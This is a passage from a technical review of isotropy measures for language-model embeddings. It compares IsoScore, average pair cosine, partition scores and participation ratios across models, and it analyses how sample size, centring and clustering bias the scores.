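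A measure from the directional view, based on the average squared cosine between vectors, meets the target exactly. If every vector is rescaled to length 1, with the origin at the centre of the ball, the points on the line have a mean square of 1 along it, and those from the ball have a mean square of 1/3 along each axis. This gives the required ratio of 3 for a line of any length. With equal numbers of points, the average squared cosine is 1/2, so the effective number of dimensions is 2, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rudman and colleagues tested only the plain average of the cosines, which is 0 for any mixture of this kind.

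Other measures built on the covariance matrix do as well as IsoScore. The inverse top share 1/p₁ and the effective rank both equal k when k variances are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting 1 and dividing by d − 1 puts them on IsoScore's scale. Both then ignore the mean, scale and rotation, fall towards 0 when one variance grows without limit, and rise linearly with the number of dimensions used. In the mixture test, each reaches 0.5 at equal numbers for some length of line:

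| Count behind the score | Line variance needed, relative to the ball's variance per axis |
|---|---|
| Inverse top share, 1/p₁ | 1 |
| Participation ratio (IsoScore) | 3 |
| Effective rank | 5.8 |

The six properties therefore do not single out IsoScore, even for someone who accepts the covariance definition.

### Clouds that separate the measures

The table uses six Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions to show where the three main measures disagree. The variance along each axis is 1 unless the table lists another value. The partition score is exact, taken over all unit vectors c, and all values come from formulas for the full distributions, not from samples.

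| Cloud | Average pair cosine | Exact partition score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round ball, centred | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Round ball, mean offset 5 | 0.03 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| Round ball, mean of 3 in every coordinate | 0.9 | near 0 | 1 |
| Centred, half of the dimensions empty | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Centred, half of the variance in one direction | 0 | near 0 | 0.004 |
| The same cloud with vectors 100 times shorter | 0 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

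The ball at an offset of 5 shows the effect of a small shift alone. Its vectors are about 28 long, so the shift hardly changes their angles. A typical vector is still about 80 degrees from the mean, and the average pair cosine stays close to zero, but the exponential in Z(c) greatly magnifies the shift. If this cloud's vectors were also 100 times shorter, its partition score would be 0.90.

When the mean is 3 in every coordinate, the ball's centre is 83 from the origin, three times the typical distance of its points from that centre. The average pair cosine is now high as well, because the vectors lie within about 18 degrees of a common axis. IsoScore is 1 for all three balls, so its users would have to check the mean separately to know that the balls differ.

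The two centred clouds with uneven variance isolate the effect of shape, which the average pair cosine does not detect. It is 0 for both, as it is for the round ball, although one cloud has no variance in 384 directions and the other has as much variance along one axis as along the remaining 767 combined. IsoScore separates them clearly. The partition score also ranks the cloud with empty dimensions above the other, but only because of the units. Its ranking depends on the difference between the largest and smallest variances, which is 1 for that cloud and 766 for the other.

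Only the units change in the last row. The average pair cosine and IsoScore stay the same, but the partition score rises from almost 0 to 0.96. A cloud with half its variance along a single line therefore scores as nearly isotropic, and far higher than a perfectly round ball slightly off centre.

No single measure in the table both distinguishes all the clouds that differ in more than units and stays the same when only the units change. The average pair cosine and IsoScore together do both, because the cosine separates the three balls from one another and IsoScore separates the shapes.

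## Language models on which the measures disagree

In 2021, Cai and colleagues concluded from average cosines that the earlier layers of language models are more isotropic than the deeper ones. Rudman and colleagues repeated their setup on GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They ran the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 through each model and computed IsoScore and four other scores for every layer. IsoScore stayed below 0.18 in all four models and did not fall significantly with depth. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of 139.

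Both findings can be true, although Rudman and colleagues attribute the earlier one to an inaccurate measure. The average pair cosine rises when the mean offset grows relative to the total variance, and IsoScore ignores the offset. GPT-2's offset is very large, since the largest and smallest entries of its mean vector alone put the centre of the cloud at least 200 from the origin. The offset can grow in deeper layers without the variance becoming less evenly spread across directions.

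The lack of a fall in the scores of GPT and GPT-2 is also weak evidence, because those scores are so close to 0 that they have little room to fall. A drop from 0.004 to 0.002 is hardly visible on a scale from 0 to 1, but it corresponds to a fall in the participation ratio from 4.1 to 2.5.

In 2021, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu used the partition score to argue that subtracting the mean makes the vectors of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa more isotropic. But subtracting the mean doesn't change the vectors' IsoScore, because it leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Rudman and colleagues also say that the partition score is close to 1 whenever the mean is zero, but this is true only for short vectors, so a centred model's partition score depends on the scale of its vectors.

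### Whether later layers are less isotropic

Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between GPT-2's vectors climbed steeply in the upper layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the top principal component's share of the variance and found that it peaked in the middle layers of every decoder they examined. In GPT-2's upper layers, therefore, the vectors point in increasingly similar directions while their variance becomes less concentrated on one axis.

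The measures also disagree on BERT, though less sharply. Its average cosine tended to rise with depth, while the top component's share stayed fairly even.

The first tokens of each text may explain the peak in the decoders. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these tokens point in almost the same direction in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, a range that excludes the last layer. If their vectors are also much longer than the others, a few of them can create a dominant axis of variance in those layers while hardly affecting the average cosine. This conjecture would also explain a second conflict, between two measures that both use only the covariance matrix.

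*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) measured IsoScore in five decoders with three to eight billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions. The score rose from about 0.004 in the early layers to a peak of about 0.012, then dropped suddenly from one layer to the next. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the rise corresponds to an increase in the participation ratio from about 17 to about 50. The middle layers were thus more isotropic than the early ones, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues found them the least isotropic. But Coskun and colleagues kept only the last token of each prompt, so their clouds contain no first tokens.

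*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* sampled tokens from whole sentences. IsoScore improved in the last layer of most of the nine decoders studied, which fits the profile of Razzhigaev and colleagues. The average cosine also improved in the Gemma 3 models, where it was high in most layers and fell sharply in the last one. The study suggests that Gemma's additional normalization steps and large vocabulary may be responsible.

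| Measure | Models | Vectors | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair cosine | GPT-2 | word occurrences | about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, near 1 in layer 12 |
| IsoScore | GPT, GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT | tokens of running text | no significant fall |
| Top component's share | decoders up to 13 billion parameters | tokens of running text | highest in the middle layers |
| IsoScore | five decoders | last token of each question | rises, then drops suddenly |
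| IsoScore | most of nine decoders | random tokens from sentences | higher in the last layer |
| Average pair cosine | Gemma 3 | random tokens from sentences | high, then much lower in the last layer |

The claim that later layers are less isotropic therefore rests mainly on average cosines from older models, and in Gemma 3 even the average cosine contradicts it at the last layer.

### Nineteen encoders in different orders

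The measures also disagree in comparisons between models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* encoded sentences from seven datasets with nineteen encoders. Ten were trained to compare texts by cosine similarity, and nine were general models such as GPT-2 and BERT. The study reports each encoder's IsoScore, the average cosine similarity between pairs of its vectors, and the share of total variance in its most variable coordinate.

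The rank correlations between these measures, calculated from the published values, are moderate to strong. IsoScore correlates at −0.70 with the average cosine and −0.82 with the top coordinate's share, and those two correlate at 0.59 with each other. The signs are as expected, because IsoScore rises with isotropy while the other two fall.

Part of the agreement comes from the four encoders with the highest IsoScores, whose average cosines are all at most 0.051. Without them, the correlation between IsoScore and average cosine weakens from −0.70 to −0.39.

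The table lists seven encoders on which the measures conflict. The participation ratios are calculated from IsoScore and the number of dimensions.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Average pair cosine | IsoScore | Participation ratio | Top coordinate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | 0.002 | about 2 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.572 | 0.002 | about 8 | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 0.954 | 0.029 | 23 | 8.4% |
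| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.466 | 0.004 | 17 | 3.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.406 | 0.008 | 34 | 2.6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.415 | 0.028 | 116 | 0.5% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.696 | 0.118 | 122 | 0.2% |

Average cosine and IsoScore rank E5-large and Mistral-7B in opposite orders because of the mean offset. Mistral-7B is more isotropic by average cosine, but E5-large has an IsoScore about thirty times higher. According to the formula that links cosine to offset, E5-large's offset is about 1.5 times the square root of its total variance, compared with 0.9 times for Mistral-7B. The E5-large cloud is therefore further from the origin relative to its size, but it is much more evenly spread around its centre.

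RoBERTa and SFR-Embedding-Mistral have almost the same IsoScore, but SFR's variance has five times as many effective dimensions. IsoScore doesn't show this difference because SFR also has more than five times as many dimensions in total. Differences in total dimensions also exaggerate the gap between RoBERTa and Mistral-7B, whose IsoScores differ by a factor of seven but whose participation ratios are 23 and 17. For the same reason, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B look equally anisotropic by IsoScore, although Qwen's participation ratio is about three times as high.

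E5-Mistral-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral have nearly the same average cosine, at 0.406 and 0.415. Both produce 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so their IsoScores can be compared fairly, and SFR's is more than three times as high. E5-Mistral's most variable coordinate also holds five times as large a share of the variance as SFR's does. The two clouds of embeddings are about equally far from the origin relative to their size, but E5-Mistral's is much more stretched.

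The top coordinate's share of the variance can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the rest of the spectrum. That share is 10.1 percent in ELECTRA, another general model, and 5.9 percent in Pythia-410M. But Pythia has the lower participation ratio, 13 compared with 17. Its top coordinate contributes only about 5 percent of the sum of squares in that ratio, so most of the concentration must come from other coordinates or from correlations between them.

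Very small shares of the variance have to be judged relative to the number of dimensions. The top coordinate holds 0.4 percent of the variance in all-MiniLM-L12, which has the highest IsoScore of all nineteen encoders, and 0.2 percent in BGE-large, whose IsoScore is a third as high. If every coordinate had the same variance, each would hold 0.26 percent in MiniLM's 384 dimensions and 0.10 percent in BGE-large's 1,024. Relative to these baselines, the top coordinate is less dominant in MiniLM than in BGE-large.

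The study does not compute a partition score. For vectors of length 1, the exact score is approximately exp(−2√a), where a is the average cosine between pairs of vectors. By this approximation, the exact score would rank the encoders in roughly the same order as the average cosine does, with scores of about 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.19 for E5-large.

### Which measure predicts when cosine fails

The study examined when cosine similarity stops being the best simple way to compare texts. It scored pairs of sentences with cosine and eighteen other formulas, then checked how well each formula's ranking matched the labels for similarity, paraphrase and inference. The outcome measure was the gain in rank correlation from replacing cosine with the best alternative.

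The gain averaged 0.055 in the nine encoders whose top coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance, and 0.001 in the other ten. A single formula gave most of the gain. It ranks the coordinates of each vector by value and correlates the two rankings, so the largest coordinate counts only as the highest rank, whatever its size.

The top coordinate's share of the variance was the best predictor of the gain, with a linear correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86. The top principal component's share was almost as good, with a linear correlation of 0.94, so the result does not depend on the choice of axes. The correlation was 0.69 for average cosine and only about 0.55 for IsoScore and the participation ratio. Without GPT-2, which is an extreme case, the linear correlation for the top coordinate falls to 0.91.

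These figures understate how useful the participation ratio is. Among the ten encoders without a dominant coordinate, IsoScore ranges from 0.028 to 0.393, but the gain is close to zero in all of them. No straight line can fit that pattern well, even if a low score reliably indicates a problem. The study notes that the broader measures come closer to the top coordinate on the rank scale, and it does not claim that its preferred measure is the only correct one.

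The participation ratio, which counts effective dimensions, would sort the encoders into the same two groups as the 1 percent threshold. The nine encoders with a dominant coordinate have participation ratios of at most 50, and the other ten have at least 53. IsoScore would not reproduce the split, because SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which has no dominant coordinate, scores lower than RoBERTa and BERT. The alternative formulas improved SFR's results by only 0.004, compared with 0.057 for RoBERTa, so SFR's participation ratio of 116 is a better guide to their benefit than its IsoScore. But the gap between 50 and 53 is narrow, so it is doubtful that one threshold would work for every encoder.

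Average cosine is a weaker predictor of whether the choice of formula matters. E5-large and its multilingual version both have average cosines of about 0.70, but other formulas bring almost no gain for them. A large offset can raise every cosine while leaving the ranking of pairs largely intact. Mistral-7B has a lower average cosine, but the choice of formula does matter for it.

This comparison also shows that GPT-2 must have a large offset, because variance along one axis cannot produce its average cosine of 0.996 on its own. The study attributes that average to the coordinate that holds 41 percent of the variance. The offset raises the average, while the dominant coordinate can distort the ranking.

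To test the role of dominant directions, the study removed the top ten principal components. In the nine affected encoders, cosine's rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by 10 percent. In the other ten encoders, removing the top components made cosine slightly worse. The experiment supports the view that a few directions cause the problem, but it cannot fully separate the effect of variance from that of offset, because part of the offset can lie along the same directions.

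Rottach and colleagues tested whether a combination of measures predicts retrieval quality better than any single measure. They summarized the vectors of each embedding model with fifteen kinds of geometric measure, including IsoScore, effective rank and average pair similarity. This profile gave better predictions on unseen document collections than the individual measures did. But the same models appeared in the training and test data, and individual models can be identified well from their profiles. The predictions may therefore be based partly on how the same model performed on other collections.

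### Cosine and IsoScore across thirty languages

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* measured the average cosine and IsoScore for each of 30 languages, at every layer of nine decoders from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It then correlated both measures with the amount of web text available in each language. If the measures captured the same property, the two correlations would be about equally strong and have opposite signs.

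In the last layer of all nine models, languages with less text tend to have higher cosines and lower IsoScores, so they are less isotropic by both measures. In the hidden layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of the Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between the amount of text and cosine is between −0.73 and −0.93, but the correlation between the amount of text and IsoScore is between −0.39 and 0.36.

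| Model and layer | Data and average cosine | Data and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, halfway | −0.93 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B, three quarters | −0.89 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B, last | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B, halfway | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last | −0.42 | 0.53 |

Three quarters of the way through Qwen3 8B, languages with little text look less isotropic by average cosine but somewhat more isotropic by IsoScore. The measures also disagree halfway through Gemma 3 1B, where languages with more text have higher average cosines, which indicate less isotropy, but also higher IsoScores, which indicate more.

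These correlations also limit how closely the two measures can agree. For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between average cosine and IsoScore must lie between about −0.97 and −0.64, so they rank the languages similarly by isotropy. Halfway through the same model, the correlation must lie between −0.42 and 0.31, which rules out strong agreement.

A few dominant directions shared by all languages could explain the difference. They would keep every language's IsoScore near 0 in the hidden layers, regardless of the remaining dimensions, while the offset could still vary between languages. Consistent with this, IsoScore differed little between groups of languages in the study. Both measures also depend on more than the amount of data. Amharic, the only language in the set with a non-Latin script, consistently departed from the pattern.

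The study also changed each measure directly by training the models further on ten African languages, in one version with a penalty on the average cosine of the last layer and in another with a penalty on low IsoScore\*, the trainable variant of IsoScore. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.18 to 0.69, while IsoScore fell slightly in eight of the nine models and rose in none. The IsoScore\* penalty raised IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.029 and changed the average cosine by less than 0.09 in either direction.

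Some of the side effects that the study calls negligible are larger than they look on IsoScore's scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine penalty reduced IsoScore by 0.003, a loss of about 12 effective dimensions out of 4,096. The IsoScore\* penalty added about 110 effective dimensions.

Penalizing one measure does little to improve the other because of how the measures are defined. A model can lower its average cosine by shifting some vectors to the opposite side of the origin until their directions cancel. If it moves them along a single axis, the offset shrinks but the variance along that axis grows, so IsoScore falls. The IsoScore\* penalty does not penalize the offset.

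Neither penalty changed performance much. Compared with ordinary continued training, the cosine penalty raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in four of the five models with at least four billion parameters and lowered it by 0.1 points in the fifth. The study concludes that separating individual vectors matters more than using all dimensions evenly, but such small differences are weak evidence for this.

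### A drop in IsoScore without a drop in intrinsic dimension

Coskun and colleagues compared IsoScore with an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on nearest-neighbour distances. At the layer where IsoScore suddenly drops, the vectors cluster by the answer to the question, but intrinsic dimension does not change significantly. Across tasks and prompts, the change in the logarithm of IsoScore had a rank correlation of only −0.10 with the change in intrinsic dimension.

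Clusters can produce this difference. The distances between four cluster centres add variance along at most three axes. Suppose a cloud in 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of 50, and half of its variance then shifts evenly onto three new axes. The participation ratio falls from 50 to about 11, and IsoScore falls from 0.012 to 0.0025. Most vectors still have their nearest neighbours inside their own cluster, so the estimate of intrinsic dimension can stay the same. The average cosine can also stay the same if the offset and total variance do not change.

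Models with larger drops tended to answer more accurately. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.84 across all models, with a drop counted as a negative change, while the correlation for the change in intrinsic dimension was only 0.03. The researchers identified the relevant layers partly by inspecting the curves, so they do not yet have an automatic way to find the drop in a new model.

Coskun and colleagues also tried to prevent the drop in isotropy by removing the top ten principal components at that layer. Accuracy fell by up to 40 percent, although Qwen3-8B largely recovered in later layers. The same removal one or two layers earlier had little effect. They take this as evidence that the drop matters causally. But the removed components probably include the axes that separate the answers, so the experiment deletes information about the answer along with the anisotropy.

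## How sample size, centring and grouping change the scores

Two researchers can agree on a definition of isotropy, measure the same layer of the same model and still report different scores. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of vectors, and some estimates are biased when that number is small. The researchers may also have subtracted different means, or one may have pooled vectors that the other kept in separate groups. More data reduces the sampling error, but the choice of mean and groups changes the score even with unlimited data.

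### Small samples look less isotropic

For N centred vectors, 1/PR is the average squared dot product over all ordered pairs, divided by the square of the average squared length. The average includes each vector's pair with itself. If all the vectors have about the same length, such a pair contributes 1, while a pair of different, independent vectors contributes 1/PR(true) on average. One pair in N is a self-pair, so

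1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/N

The sample value is therefore always too low on average, and it cannot exceed N. The table shows the values that the formula gives.

| True PR | 100 points | 768 points | 5,000 points | 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 88 | 384 | 666 | 762 |
| 100 | 50 | 88 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A perfectly isotropic cloud sampled with as many points as dimensions has an IsoScore of about 0.5 instead of 1. A small sample hardly changes the scores of strongly anisotropic clouds, so it also shrinks the differences between clouds. With 100 points, true participation ratios of 768 and 100 are measured as about 88 and 50.

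*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* demonstrates the bias on a Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions. Four of the variances are 10, 6, 4 and 4, and the other 764 are 1. The cloud's participation ratio is 788²/932, or 666, which corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.867 (the paper gives 0.86). For a sample of 700 points, the formula predicts that the participation ratio falls to 341 and the score to 0.44.

The bias depends on how the number of points compares with the true participation ratio. The paper instead attributes it to covariance matrices that become singular when there are fewer points than dimensions, and advises using far more points than dimensions. For a cloud with a true participation ratio of 10, the estimate from 100 points in 768 dimensions is only 9 percent too low, even though the covariance matrix is singular. With 1,536 points the matrix is invertible, but the estimate for an isotropic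 cloud is still a third too low. Keeping the error below 10 percent requires about nine times as many points as the true participation ratio.

A fixed sample size also biases scores against larger models. With 4,096 points, an isotropic cloud scores 0.91 in 384 dimensions but 0.50 in 4,096 dimensions.

The formula assumes independent points, but tokens from the same sentence are not independent. If the tokens of each sentence were nearly identical, the effective sample size would be the number of sentences. Counting tokens can therefore overstate how adequate a sample is.

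The partition score has its own small-sample bias, because a finite sample from a centred distribution rarely has a mean of exactly zero. The typical distance of the sample mean from zero is √(total variance / N), where N is the number of points. For a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions with a variance of 1 per axis, 10,000 points give a distance of about 0.28. The partition function in the direction away from the sample mean is then about exp(−0.55), or 0.57, times its value in the direction towards it. The exact partition score can therefore be at most about 0.57, although the distribution's true score is 1.

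The average pair cosine does not have this kind of bias as long as the average leaves out self-pairs.

### Correcting the participation ratio

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, because they can record only a limited number of trials. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) reports that dimensionality estimates from a finite number of trials tend to be too low.

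Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a scaling law that also covers recordings of only some of the neurons. If P is the number of stimuli and Q the number of recorded neurons, then

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/P + 1/Q

The law assumes that the data are centred, that all rows have similar lengths, as do all columns, and that all three numbers are large. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's hidden state, so the 1/Q term drops out, leaving the formula above.

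Subtracting 1/N from 1/PR(sample) is an unreliable correction when the vectors' lengths vary. Chun and colleagues instead remove the cause of the bias by writing the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of matrix entries, and leaving out the products in which the same point appears where two independent points should. Centring adds more overlaps, because every point contributes to the sample mean, so their formula includes averages over four different points and needs a sample of at least four. The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, which Chun and colleagues find negligible in most cases.

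In one simulation, the true dimensionality was 50. For 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the scaling law predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. The corrected estimator recovered the true value across wide ranges of stimulus and neuron counts.

Chun and colleagues also tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the uncorrected estimate fell, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for the sampling of neurons made almost no difference, as expected, because all 4,096 coordinates were available.

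They then estimated every layer from a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language. The uncorrected participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and fell again, and the correction revealed finer differences between layers. With 48 points, the uncorrected value cannot reach 48, so it compresses differences among layers of high dimensionality. Coskun and colleagues found a similar rise in the middle layers of other decoders using IsoScore. Both studies kept only the last token of each text, so their point clouds exclude the first tokens that may lower the middle layers' scores in other studies.

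No correction can make up for a very small sample. Subtracting 1/N from the reciprocal of the sample value, then inverting the result, removes the average error but magnifies the random error. Suppose 100 points from an isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions give a sample value of 88.5. The correction recovers 768, but it would turn a sample value of 87.5 into about 700 and one of 89.5 into about 850.

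### IsoScore* and borrowed covariance

IsoScore* takes another approach to small samples. It mixes the covariance matrix of the sample, Σ_X, with that of a much larger reference sample from the same distribution, Σ_S. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The algorithm in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* computes

Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ)Σ_X + ζΣ_S

and then applies the usual steps of IsoScore to the eigenvalues of Σ_ζ. The weight ζ lies between 0 and 1. The motive was training: a model sees only a small batch of text at each step, and an unstable score would give it an unstable penalty.

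The paper's main text prints the weights the other way round, as ζΣ_X + (1 − ζ)Σ_S. This is probably a misprint, because everything else in the paper supports the algorithm. One appendix proves that IsoScore* equals IsoScore when ζ is 0, and another describes ζ = 1 as using no covariance information from the batch. The authors' slides for *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* also equate the two scores at ζ = 0.

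The difference is large for small samples. If the sample has N points and the reference M, and the two are independent, mixing them gives

1/PR ≈ 1/PR(true) + (1 − ζ)²/N + ζ²/M

The table applies this to the cloud with a true score of 0.867, using 700 sample points and 75,000 reference points, as in the paper's test. The scores are calculated, not measured.

| ζ | Score with the algorithm's weights | Score with the main text's weights |
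|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The paper uses ζ = 0.2 when it compares isotropy with performance. With the algorithm's weights, that setting removes less than a quarter of the bias at 700 points, so scores from small samples remain too low.

When both samples come from the same distribution, larger values of ζ bring the score closer to the truth because they rely more on the reference sample. But if a researcher wanted to know whether one group of texts is less isotropic than the rest, a reference drawn from all texts would hide part of the difference, and at ζ = 1 every group would get the same score. The estimator of Chun and colleagues suits such comparisons better because it needs no reference.

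For cases without a large reference sample, the paper describes an older form of shrinkage that adds ζ times the identity matrix to Σ_X. This makes the matrix invertible, but it would be a poor basis for an isotropy score because the score would depend on the vectors' units. Points along a line in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1, should score 0, but with ζ = 0.2 they would score 0.97. If the points were 100 times further apart, they would score 0.00004.

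### Rare, very long vectors

The term 1/N in the formula for the sample PR is correct only when the vectors have similar lengths. When lengths vary, the term is multiplied by the average fourth power of the lengths divided by the square of their average squared length. If 1 percent of the vectors, all of about the same length, account for nearly all of the squared length, this factor is close to 100, so 10,000 vectors give about as much bias as 100 vectors of equal length.

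When the long vectors all point the same way, the true participation ratio is low and this bias hardly matters, but the score depends on whether the sample includes any of them. Suppose a cloud in 768 dimensions is round except that one token in a thousand is displaced by 30 times the typical distance from the centre, always in the same direction. Nearly half of the total variance lies along that direction, and the true IsoScore is 0.0045. A sample of 1,000 tokens scores below 0.005 if it includes at least one displaced token, but it has a 37 percent chance of including none and scoring about 0.57.

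Averaging the scores of several such samples would give a number that doesn't describe any of them. Reporting the score with and without the longest vectors, and how many of those vectors the sample contains, would be more informative.

### A thousand pairs are enough for the average cosine

Rudman and colleagues average the cosines of 100,000 random pairs, and observe that the most common tools use a small number. But a small number of pairs cannot explain a very high average. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and the mean of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 1/√1000, or 0.032. If the true average were 0.6, an estimate of 0.99 would be more than twelve standard errors too high.

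Real errors are usually far smaller. The survey of almost orthogonal vectors found standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.10 for the input embeddings of four models, which would give standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. If 1,000 vectors are drawn and all their pairs are averaged, the pairs are not independent because they share vectors, but the standard error is still at most about 0.032.

The choice of tokens can matter more than sampling error. Ethayarajh used short test sentences, while Timkey and van Schijndel used inputs of 128 tokens. Shorter inputs make first tokens a larger share of the sample. In GPT-2's middle layers, the vectors of first tokens line up with one another, while pairs of other tokens have an average cosine of 0.62. If first tokens were at right angles to all the others, the overall average would be 0.61 with 128-token inputs but 0.53 with 12-token inputs. That difference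 is more than twice the largest possible standard error from 1,000 independent pairs.

A very common word has less influence than its frequency suggests. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the tokens, only 0.25 percent of token pairs are two occurrences of "the".

In GPT-2's last layer, Ethayarajh's average cosine similarity was close to 1, while Timkey and van Schijndel's was 0.885. This gap is too large to be pair-sampling error. First tokens do not explain it either, because they line up in layers 2 to 11 but not in the last layer, so the cause remains unknown.

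### Centring changes the question

Researchers can centre a matrix of activations in two ways. Subtracting each coordinate's average over all inputs moves the mean activation vector to the origin, which is what centring means elsewhere in this literature. Subtracting each input's average over all coordinates removes only the part of each vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so any mean offset in other directions remains. Chun and colleagues call the resulting participation ratios "task dimensionality" and "neuron dimensionality", and note that the two generally differ.

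Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether their results depended on centring. Besides a plain request for a metaphor, they gave the 15 models five reworded requests intended to produce more varied answers. The most effective rewording, which asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, raised the average participation ratio of all the centred responses to a topic from 13.8 to 44.8. They report that without centring, all five rewordings still gave higher ratios than the plain request, although the ratios themselves were smaller.

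Their other figures limit how large the uncentred participation ratio can be. Their vectors have length 1, so the squared length of the mean vector is 1 minus the total variance. For the plain request, the average total variance was 0.341 with all models pooled. The mean direction therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the summed squares, and the uncentred participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.66², or 2.3. For the responses of a single model, with an average total variance of 0.191, the limit is about 1.5.

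An uncentred participation ratio this close to 1 mostly measures the length of the mean vector, and hence the average cosine. The gains measured without centring therefore largely reflect the fall in average cosine, which Schaeffer and colleagues report separately. They support the result less than they seem to, because they give little evidence about whether the responses vary in more directions.

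Leaving out the centring could also reverse their ranking of topics. Metaphors about time ranked as the most diverse after centring, but had a total variance within models of only 0.144, so without centring their participation ratio could be at most about 1.4. The ratio for food, the topic with the largest total variance, could reach 1.8. Time would probably become the least diverse topic.

### Local and global isotropy

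A cloud can be anisotropic as a whole and isotropic in each of its parts. If a cloud consists of equally large groups, its covariance matrix splits into two terms, as Schaeffer and colleagues set out for responses from different models:

Σ_pooled = average Σ_within + Σ_between

The first term is the average of the groups' covariance matrices, and the second is the covariance matrix of the group means. The mean of the whole cloud does not affect IsoScore, but the group means do, through Σ_between.

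For example, if two round clusters of the same size in 768 dimensions are far enough apart that half of the total variance lies along the line between their centres, the pooled cloud has an IsoScore of 0.004, while each cluster scores 1. Conversely, if many small groups have their centres spread evenly in all directions, the pooled cloud can score nearly 1 even if each group is a short line with a score of 0.

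For the metaphors from the plain request, the variance within models was 0.191 of the pooled 0.341, and differences between the models' means made up the remaining 44 percent. Fifteen means span at most 14 axes, and their effective rank was about 6.5. For a topic with these average values, the differences between models alone limit the pooled participation ratio to about 33, however varied each model's own responses are.

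The effective rank was 17.4 within models and 43.7 for the pooled responses, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider consistent with pooling adding new directions of variation. But the first value comes from 50 responses per model and the second from 750 pooled responses, and the larger sample would tend to have a higher effective rank even if all the models drew from the same distribution. Drawing 50 responses at random from the pool would give a fairer comparison.

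Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models' hidden states form clusters, and that the clusters are close to isotropic once each is centred on its own mean. The whole layer can still have a low IsoScore, because its covariance includes Σ_between, which centring each cluster removes. The layer's average cosine can also be high, because it depends on where the clusters lie relative to the origin.

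The strength of their result depends on which measure they used. Centring alone brings the average cosine of most clusters close to 0, so a low average cosine is not evidence that the variance within each cluster is spread evenly across directions. Only a measure of shape, such as the participation ratio, could show that.

Clustering can also make the parts look more isotropic than the whole when no real clusters exist. For example, suppose a Gaussian version of the spiked cloud has half its variance along one of 768 axes. If the cloud is cut in two at its centre, perpendicular to that axis, each half keeps 36 percent of the original variance along the axis and has a participation ratio of 14, compared with 4 for the whole cloud. A useful control would be to apply the same clustering algorithm to a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the hidden states.

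Small clusters bias the scores in the other direction. A perfectly round cluster of 100 points in 768 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 88 and an IsoScore of 0.11, so it would look strongly anisotropic without a correction for sample size.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* computes its IsoScore* penalty during training on the hidden states of all layers together. If the layers have different means, those differences add variance along a few axes. The pooled score can therefore be low even if every layer is isotropic, and a change in the score may come from the layers' means moving relative to one another.

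Chun and colleagues measure local dimensionality without dividing a cloud into clusters. They compute their corrected participation ratio from the points within a given radius of each point and average the results. On a closed curve that winds evenly through 768 dimensions, this average would fall from 768 to 1 as the radius shrinks, so it would be correct to call the curve 768-dimensional globally and one-dimensional locally.

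In tests on noisy artificial data with known local dimensionality, the corrected estimate recovered the true value at the smallest radius, with at least four points in each neighbourhood, whereas the uncorrected participation ratio was too low. TwoNN's estimate was much too high because noise dominates at the short nearest-neighbour distances it uses. Razzhigaev and colleagues' estimates for language models rely on the same distances, so any small, irregular variation in hidden states could inflate them too.

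## Do transformers have narrow-cone representations?

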